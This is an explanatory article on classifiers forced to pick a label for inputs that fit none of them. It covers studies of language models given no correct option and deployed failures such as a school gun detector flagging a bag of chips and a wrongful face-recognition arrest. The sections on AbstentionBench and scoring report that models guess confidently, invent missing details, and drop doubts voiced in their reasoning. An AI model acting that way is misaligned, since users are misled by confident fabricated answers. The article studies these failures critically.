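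Adding a pizza label takes five words and no retraining, which is a real advantage over an ordinary classifier. But the engineer has to anticipate pizzas, and a model given only the labels cat, dog and pizza still has to assign one of them to a picture of a bicycle.

A chat model writes its answer in free text, so it can reply that the picture shows neither animal. It can't give that reply if a program accepts only the letter A or B. Even without this restriction, the model may pick one of the options.

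### Current models when the right option is missing

Researchers test this by removing the right answer from multiple-choice questions. In results from autumn 2026, current models usually reject plainly irrelevant options but often accept plausible wrong ones.

*When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) covers decision models, which assign probabilities to the choices on a list. When the list held only "none of the above" and choices drawn at random from elsewhere in the dataset, the models selected "none" for 93% to 100% of the lists. This test is the closest to the pizza example. When the list kept the question's own wrong answers, the models selected "none" for 79% to 88% of the lists from HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, but for only 7% to 37% of the lists from ECtHR, which uses cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The gap resembles the one between far and near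 OOD inputs. Without a "none" option, the models' average confidence in a wrong choice was 0.49 to 0.71 on HotpotQA, and 0.74 to 0.87 on ECtHR and a third dataset.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) reports a harder test of eight current models on Arctic science. When the right answer was present, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2% of questions, the Gemini models on about 6%, the Claude models on 36% to 49%, and ChatGPT Astra on 63%. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised these rates by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points, averaging about 5. The rise was statistically significant for only two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra. If abstaining counts as flagging the question, a 5-point rise gives an AUROC of about 0.53, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

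A model that abstains often may therefore just be cautious, and its abstentions may be a poor sign of whether a right answer is on the list. This test is less like the pizza example, though, because a model that can't answer a question about the Arctic has no way to tell that the right answer is missing, whereas a chat model can identify a pizza.

Models differ widely in how often they recognize that no option fits. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) allowed eleven models to answer "none" to questions whose right answer was missing. They still gave a false answer between 12% and 97.5% of the time, depending on the model. A stricter score gave credit for a group of questions only if a model matched every remaining answer correctly and declined every question whose answer was missing. Gemini 3.8 Flash did this for 30% of the groups, and five of the models never did.

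Older and smaller models were generally bad at saying that no option fits. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) found that every model tested except GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini was right at most 48.5% of the time when "none of the above" replaced the right option. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was right on only 3.2% of such questions and mostly picked the name of something well known instead.

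### Questions about the wrong picture

Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, ran similar tests on models that answer questions about images, and they describe the task as an extension of OOD detection. They altered questions from MMBench, a standard multiple-choice collection, in three ways:

- They removed the right option (820 questions).
- They replaced all the options with a list from an unrelated question (919 questions).
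- They paired the question with an unrelated image (356 questions).

The researchers also checked the altered questions by hand, because removing the correct option doesn't always make a question unanswerable. If "friends" is the right description of some people in a photograph and is removed, but "colleagues" is still on the list, a model could reasonably choose "colleagues".

A model that rejected every question would get a perfect score on the altered ones. Miyai and colleagues therefore counted a success only when a model got both the ordinary question and its altered version right for every rotation of the options. They tested each model with no hint, with "none of the above" as an extra option, and with an instruction to give that answer if all the options were wrong. The table shows the results for questions with the right option removed.

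| Model | Accuracy on ordinary questions | Both right, no hint | Both right, extra option | Both right, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 74.4% | 0.6% | 38.8% | 37.1% |
| CogVLM | 71.5% | 0.5% | 39.3% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 76.7% | 18.3% | 18.2% | 38.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 84.3% | 53.2% | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4V | 80.0% | 49.0% | 50.5% | 56.1% |

LLaVA-1.5 scored less than 6 points below GPT-4V on ordinary questions, but without a hint it almost never rejected a list of options with no right answer. With an unrelated image, LLaVA-1.5 scored 0% and GPT-4V scored 62.4%. Across all seven models in the study, those with higher accuracy on ordinary questions tended to be better at rejecting unanswerable ones, though the link could be weak when "none" was an option.

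The best prompt depended on the model. The extra option helped LLaVA-1.5 a great deal but nearly halved LLaVA-NeXT-34B's score. Miyai and colleagues suspect that the LLaVA-NeXT training data had no questions where "none of the above" was the correct answer. The instruction made CogVLM answer "none of the above" to most ordinary questions as well.

Further training on unanswerable questions worked better than prompting in most cases. It raised LLaVA-NeXT-34B from 53.2% to 63.8% on questions with the right option removed. Training on these questions, whose remaining options are plausible, also helped the model with the easier task of rejecting lists of unrelated options, but training on unrelated lists did not help with the harder questions. After training on questions with the right option removed, the model rejected 96.4% of unrelated lists, but only 63.8% of questions about the wrong image.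 After training on unrelated lists, it rejected 46.7% of questions with the right option removed.

These models are now old. In tests from 2026, models rejected random choices at high rates, which suggests that current models handle the easy cases much better, although those tests used text.

### Questions with no answer, and the effect of reasoning

Some questions can't be answered however many options a model has. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. The researchers tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including questions with false premises, missing details or no known answer. Another language model judged whether each response abstained, which included expressing uncertainty or pointing out the problem.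 Its judgments agreed with human ones 88% of the time.

Models abstained on nearly all of the unanswerable questions in a set to which nobody knows the answers, but on nearly none of those in MediQ, a medical set. Among Llama models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, size made almost no difference to the average abstention rate. More accurate models abstained more often on maths problems with missing information, but less often on questions whose answers had changed since training.

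Reasoning training, which teaches a model to write out its working before it answers, made models worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the models they were built from. Abstention fell by 24% on average, and it fell even in maths and science, where s1.1 had become more accurate on answerable questions. Some of these tests gave only the final question of a maths problem, and the reasoning models often made up the missing information. Letting s1.1 write more working raised its accuracy further, but its abstention stayed the same or fell.

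Doubts often appeared in the working but not in the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. A system prompt describing when not to answer made both reasoning and ordinary models abstain more often, without many more needless refusals. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness. They tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the 24% figure may not hold for current ones.

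### Why scoring by accuracy rewards guessing

One possible cause is the way developers score their models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare a language model to a student who guesses in an exam. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. A guess with a one-in-four chance of being right then earns 0.25 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Over 1,000 such questions, a model that always guesses earns about 250 points and gives about 750 wrong answers without losing any points for them.

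A penalty for wrong answers can reverse this. If a wrong answer costs L points and the model has a probability p of being right, its average score for answering is

p − L × (1 − p)

which is above zero only when p is greater than L / (1 + L). With a penalty of 1, the one-in-four guess has an average score of 0.25 − 0.75, or −0.5, so "I don't know" is the better response.

| Chance of being right | Average score, no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
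|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | −0.50 | −2.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is another form of Chow's rule. A penalty of 9 gives a threshold of 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust how often it abstains. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave only partial credit.

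In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the same team tested how this scoring affects a simple method for reducing errors. A model answers a factual question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. With GPT-5, the method lowered accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. These figures imply that wrong answers fell from 44% of the questions to 14%. When the question stated the scoring rule, the method improved the scores of all four models tested, with or without a penalty.

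Stating the penalty also helped by itself, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18. But the models still guessed too much. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the agreement check, so they would have done better by never answering.

This shows that accuracy scores can count against a useful remedy, but not how much they have caused today's models to guess. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence about training. Giving models moderate credit for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

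The argument applies less well to the pizza example, because when no option is right, a guess scores nothing under accuracy scoring and so has no advantage over abstaining. But if nearly every question in training and testing has a right option, a model gains almost nothing by learning to reject the whole list. LLaVA-NeXT's trouble with "none of the above" fits this explanation.

### Truth classifiers and statements that are neither

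The forced choice also occurs when researchers try to read truth from a language model's internal activity. They record the numbers the model computes as it processes a statement, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to label the statement true or false. A typical probe computes a weighted sum of those numbers and labels the statement "true" if the sum is above a threshold and "false" otherwise, so a statement that is neither true nor false still gets one of the two labels.

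Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested such probes on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. Some were true, some were false, and some were about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Neither place exists, so a model can't have learned whether the statement is true. The tests covered 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters.

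Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used conformal prediction to let three true-or-false probes abstain. This method uses labelled examples to set thresholds, then returns a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. They counted the answer as "neither" if the set was empty or contained both "true" and "false". The probes still frequently and confidently labelled invented statements true or false. The method's guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that new statements come from the same distribution as the labelled examples.

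Asking the models directly had a different weakness, in that they tended to overuse one label. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, answered "false" too often.

Probes trained with "neither" as a third class did substantially better. The best, sAwMIL, combines three classifiers, each separating one class from the other two. It uses the model's activity at every part of a statement, whereas most earlier probes use only the activity at the end. It also generalized best to topics it hadn't been trained on, such as medicines when it was trained on cities.

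These probes also suggest that the models represent truth and falsehood separately, rather than as opposite ends of one scale. The "true" and "false" directions that sAwMIL found had an average effective rank of 1.93. This measure would be 1 if the two directions lay on a single line, and its maximum for two directions is 2. A low score for "true" is therefore not the same as a high score for "false", and a probe with a single scale can't distinguish them.

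The comparison favours the three-class probes, because they were trained on invented statements and the true-or-false probes weren't. Like adding an "anything else" class to an image classifier, this training works best when the examples resemble later inputs. A probe might learn to recognise made-up names such as "Staakess" instead of a lack of knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say the invented statements need further validation and suggest testing more natural examples, such as facts from after a model's training.

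## What deployed classifiers have done with unexpected objects

In an experiment, researchers choose the unfamiliar inputs and know the right answer for each one. Operators of a deployed classifier usually learn about an error only when it causes a problem, and by then people and other systems have acted on the classifier's label. Official investigations sometimes make it possible to distinguish the classifier's part in an incident from theirs.

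### A bag of chips at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, four teenagers were waiting for a ride home outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. One of them was holding a bag of Doritos. Omnilert's Gun Detect, a program that searches the school's security camera video for visible firearms, flagged him. The students sued in November 2026. Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilalert?* that, according to their lawsuit, the software gave a 90% probability that a firearm was present.

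Omnilert's staff check such flags before anyone at the school receives them, and they passed this one on. Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two school safety managers and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct, and the first officer arrived at 7:23. Simpson's *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (2026) summarises the lawsuit's account, in which eight officers came, several with guns drawn, and handcuffed and searched all four students.

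The classifier made the first error and Omnilert's reviewers failed to catch it, but the armed response came after people had corrected both mistakes. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated why the correction didn't reach the principal. According to The Baltimore Banner, its report found that someone who opened the alert on a phone and zoomed in on the student's hand could overlook the cancellation message. Fifteen people had received the alert, most of whom had no role in deciding how to respond. Omnilert called the alert a "false positive" but said that the system had responded as designed, The Baltimore Sun (2025) reported. Both statements can be true because the design relies on people to catch the software's mistakes.

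It is less clear why the software flagged the student. The inspector general found that the bag alone did not trigger the alert. The software responded to the movement and position of the student's hand, which was near his hip or pocket and held something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, at a slight angle. Matthews adds that the object's reflective surface contributed. The Baltimore Banner reports that an Omnilert spokesperson blamed the lighting and other problems with the image but declined to release it. The student, who said police had shown him the image, thought it looked like a bag of chips.

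If the inspector general is right, the network may have learned to associate guns with a certain way of holding the hand, a shortcut like using grass to recognize cows. This is a guess, and testing it would require access to the network.

The case also differs from the pizza problem because the gun detector had a correct answer available for the Doritos, "no gun," so a forced choice between two wrong labels can't explain the error. Like an added "anything else" class, that answer is only as reliable as its training examples. An outsider who hasn't seen those examples can't tell whether a shiny bag at hip height was unlike anything in them or was a familiar kind of object that the network misclassified.

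### What the inspector general's figures count

Matthews reports that the inspector general's investigation found that Omnilert's monitors filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts they passed to the school district between November 2023 and November 2025 required police notification. If both rates applied throughout, about 400 of every 10,000 flags reached the district and fewer than four required police notification.

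The lawsuit alleges, based on the second figure, that more than 99% of alerts were false positives. This doesn't follow, because some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. If a student brings a realistic toy pistol to school and a safety manager recognises it as a toy, nobody calls the police, but most people would still want the software to flag it.

Even if every one of those alerts had been a mistake, 99% would be the share of alerts that were wrong, not the software's error rate. That share depends heavily on how often guns appear. The false-alarm rate is the share of gun-free images that set off an alert, and it can't be calculated because nobody has published the number of images the software checked. The figures also leave out any guns it missed.

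They do cast some doubt on the 90%. If the software were right nine times out of ten when it gave that probability, the district should have found a real gun, or at least a good replica, behind most such alerts. The scores of the other alerts aren't public, and many may have been lower, so we can't make a proper comparison. But fewer than 1% is far below 90%, and a school official who read "90%" as the chance of a gun would probably have been badly misled.

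### Rare guns and thousands of cameras

Nearly all of a detector's alerts can be false even when its false-alarm rate is tiny. The district said it had connected more than 7,000 cameras to the software, while the inspector general counted 9,500. Using the lower number, if the software checked one image per second from each camera for ten hours a day, it would check 252 million images a day, or about 45 billion in a 180-day school year.

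Suppose a real gun comes into view once a year, the software always flags it, and the human monitors always pass the alert on. The monitors also remove 96% of the false alarms.

| False-alarm rate per image | False alarms per day | False alarms per school year | Left after the monitors' check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 252 | About 45,400 | About 1,800 |
| 1 in 10 million | 25 | About 4,500 | About 180 |
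| 1 in 100 million | 2 or 3 | About 450 | About 18 |

In the first row, the software is right on 99.9999% of gun-free images, yet only about one in 1,800 alerts that reach the school is real. In the last row, about one in 19 is real. For half of the software's own alerts to be real, it could make only one false alarm in 45 billion images.

No ordinary test could establish a rate that low. A classifier with a perfect score on 10,000 photographs could still have a false alarm rate of 0.03%, which would mean about 75,000 false alarms a day.

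False alarms come in clusters, which the table doesn't account for. A bag that looks like a gun in one image probably looks like one in the next, and a well-designed program would combine these into a single alert. Counting alerts per camera avoids the problem. The Baltimore Banner reports that staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023. If they received 3,000 over two school years, after monitors had removed 96% of the original flags, the software would have raised about 75,000 flags. With 7,000 cameras, that is roughly one flag per camera every 34 school days. A person watching one camera would think the software rarely flagged anything, even though almost everything it flagged was harmless.

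### The Wi-Fi detector in Pennsylvania

Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania tried a weapon detector that uses Wi-Fi signals instead of cameras. The detector, CurvePoint's Wi-AI, measures how people and the things they carry disturb the signals, and searches for patterns that suggest a concealed weapon. In December 2025, *Hempfield Area joins Chartiers Valley in piloting AI weapon detector* (Reese, 2025) reported the district's plan to join the pilot.

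When the system was installed, CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, said that the current model "operates at a 95% accuracy" and had a false positive rate of about 4% in testing, according to CBS News' *How AI technology could help Pittsburgh-area schools enhance security*. By November 2026 the school had switched it off. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that the system had trouble telling weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. According to the article, the school had hoped for 95% accuracy, but the superintendent said the system was "not near 95%". Smith replied that Hempfield was a test site, not an operational deployment, and blamed "environmental challenges" for the unreliable results.

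Even the advertised performance would have been hard for a school to manage. Suppose that 4% of people without a weapon set off an alarm. A school with 1,000 students would have 40 false alarms every morning and 7,200 in a school year. If one student brought a gun once that year, a program that never raised an alarm would be right about 179,999 of the 180,000 arrivals, an accuracy of 99.9994%. So the 95% figure means little unless we know how many people in the test were carrying weapons, and neither report describes the test.

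The fall from 95% to something well below it is consistent with inputs changing between the test and everyday use. The school never published its own accuracy figure, so the size of the fall is unknown. The system failed on binders and water bottles, which anyone could have predicted students would carry. The company may have had too few examples of them in its training data. Or a metal bottle and a handgun may disturb a Wi-Fi signal so similarly that the measurements don't contain enough information to tell them apart, in which case more training on the same measurements wouldn't solve the problem.

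### Searching for a face that isn't in the database

Police face recognition is closer to the dog-or-cat classifier. The program converts a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, compares that list with the one for each photograph in a database, and ranks the people pictured by similarity. If the police have set it to return the closest matches however low their scores, it will return someone even when the person they are looking for isn't in the database.

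The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests face recognition programs. Its *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) found that the most accurate ones could search a database of 12 million people for a match to a good portrait photograph with an error rate below 0.2%. That rate covers only searches for people who were in the database.

NIST tests those searches separately, measuring how often a program returns a candidate above a chosen similarity threshold. Setting this threshold involves the same trade-off as setting the threshold for an out-of-distribution detector.

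A large database makes false matches more likely. If each comparison between two different people has a one-in-a-million chance of passing the threshold, a search of 12 million people for someone who isn't among them will produce 12 false matches on average. If the chance is one in a billion, about 1.2% of such searches will produce at least one false match. This assumes the comparisons are independent, which they aren't for close relatives, for example.

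Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a watch theft he had not committed. Kashmir Hill reported the case in the *New York Times* article *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020). Michigan State Police had run a face search of a database using a poor-quality still from the shop's security video, and the search returned Williams's driving licence photograph. The resulting report carried a warning in capital letters that it was not a positive identification and did not justify an arrest. Detectives then showed a photo line-up that included Williams to a security contractor who had seen only the video of the theft, and she picked him. The police held him for about 30 hours. Detroit settled his lawsuit in 2024 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest people based on a face search alone.

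The arrest shows how a "closest match" can lead to an accusation when the people who receive it ignore a written warning. The thief may still have been in the database, because with an image that poor, the program might have ranked the wrong people highly anyway.

### A pedestrian away from a crosswalk

In an older case, a classifier that had a label for unfamiliar objects still contributed to a death. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was going about 44 miles per hour, but the software never labelled her a pedestrian.

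| Seconds before impact | Label |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle |
| 5.2 | Other |
| 4.2 | Vehicle |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other |
| 2.6 | Bicycle |
| 1.5 | Unknown |
| 1.2 | Bicycle |

Uber's engineers had not designed the software to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although "pedestrian" was one of its labels. The changes of label also made its predictions worse. The software predicted where an object would go from its label and its earlier positions, but stopped using the earlier positions each time the label changed. It treated an object labelled "other" as stationary, and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would keep moving along its lane. So although the sensors had tracked the woman moving steadily across the road, the software didn't predict that she would walk into the car's path.

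The car's software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but did not respond for another second. Uber had built in this delay because the software raised so many false alarms that braking for each one would have been hazardous. The company had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. The person in the driver's seat was supposed to step in but had been looking at a phone. The NTSB named that inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

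"Other" and "unknown" were reasonable labels for a shape the software couldn't identify. They didn't help, because the rest of the software treated unidentified objects as if they would stay still, when the cautious response would have been to slow down. This was development software from 2018, so the case is poor evidence about the driverless cars now on the roads.

### What incident reports leave out

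News reports are a biased sample of what classifiers do. A detector that mistakes a bag of chips for a gun makes the news if police arrive with weapons drawn, but probably not if a safety manager dismisses the alert in two minutes. Reports of successes are selective too. ZeroEyes, another maker of gun-detection software, told Undark that it had identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns, but the article, *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026), gives no count of its false alarms. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, notes that one district's system has detected six real firearms. Those detections matter to the schools concerned and are a reason not to judge these systems by the chip-bag error alone, but calculating a detection rate would also require the number of guns missed.

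Some failures that look like classification errors have other causes. In January 2025 a student shot and killed another student at Antioch High School in Nashville, where Omnilert's software was running but did not detect the gun. According to the company, the gun was never in view of the cameras that ran the software, so even a perfect classifier would have missed it. A student injured in the attack has sued Omnilert, arguing that it did not adequately disclose such limits, and no court has yet ruled on the claim.

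Reliable test results are also scarce. Undark found no independent, peer-reviewed studies of how well commercial AI weapon detectors work, in schools or anywhere else. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission barred Evolv, which sells AI-based entry scanners, from making unsupported claims about its products. The investigation behind that order covered a case where a student got a hunting knife past a scanner and, according to police, stabbed a classmate. Maryland has commissioned a two-year study of weapon detection in schools, but according to the Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025), the published versions will leave out information about individual schools and school systems, which state law protects. There are good security reasons for this, but parents in Baltimore County won't learn from the study how well their own district's detector works.

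Because of these gaps, the incidents cannot show whether classifiers with higher test accuracy cause fewer of them. Finding out would require the test accuracy of many deployed systems and a full count of each one's inputs and errors.

A system made by Flock Safety detects gunfire in San Jose, California, and alerts police. Northeastern University's *The Mystery of AI Gunshot Detection Accuracy Is Finally Unraveling* reports on data released by the city's privacy office. In its first four months the system sent 123 alerts. The city confirmed 50% of them as gunfire and 34% as false, set off by sounds such as fireworks, construction and backfiring cars. After the company recalibrated the sensors in July 2023, 81% of alerts were confirmed as gunfire, 7% were false, and the rest were undetermined. Even these partial records let people in San Jose judge how far to trust an alert, and see that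 adjusting the system to local conditions had probably helped. But the records cover only the alerts, so they don't show how many gunshots the sensors missed.
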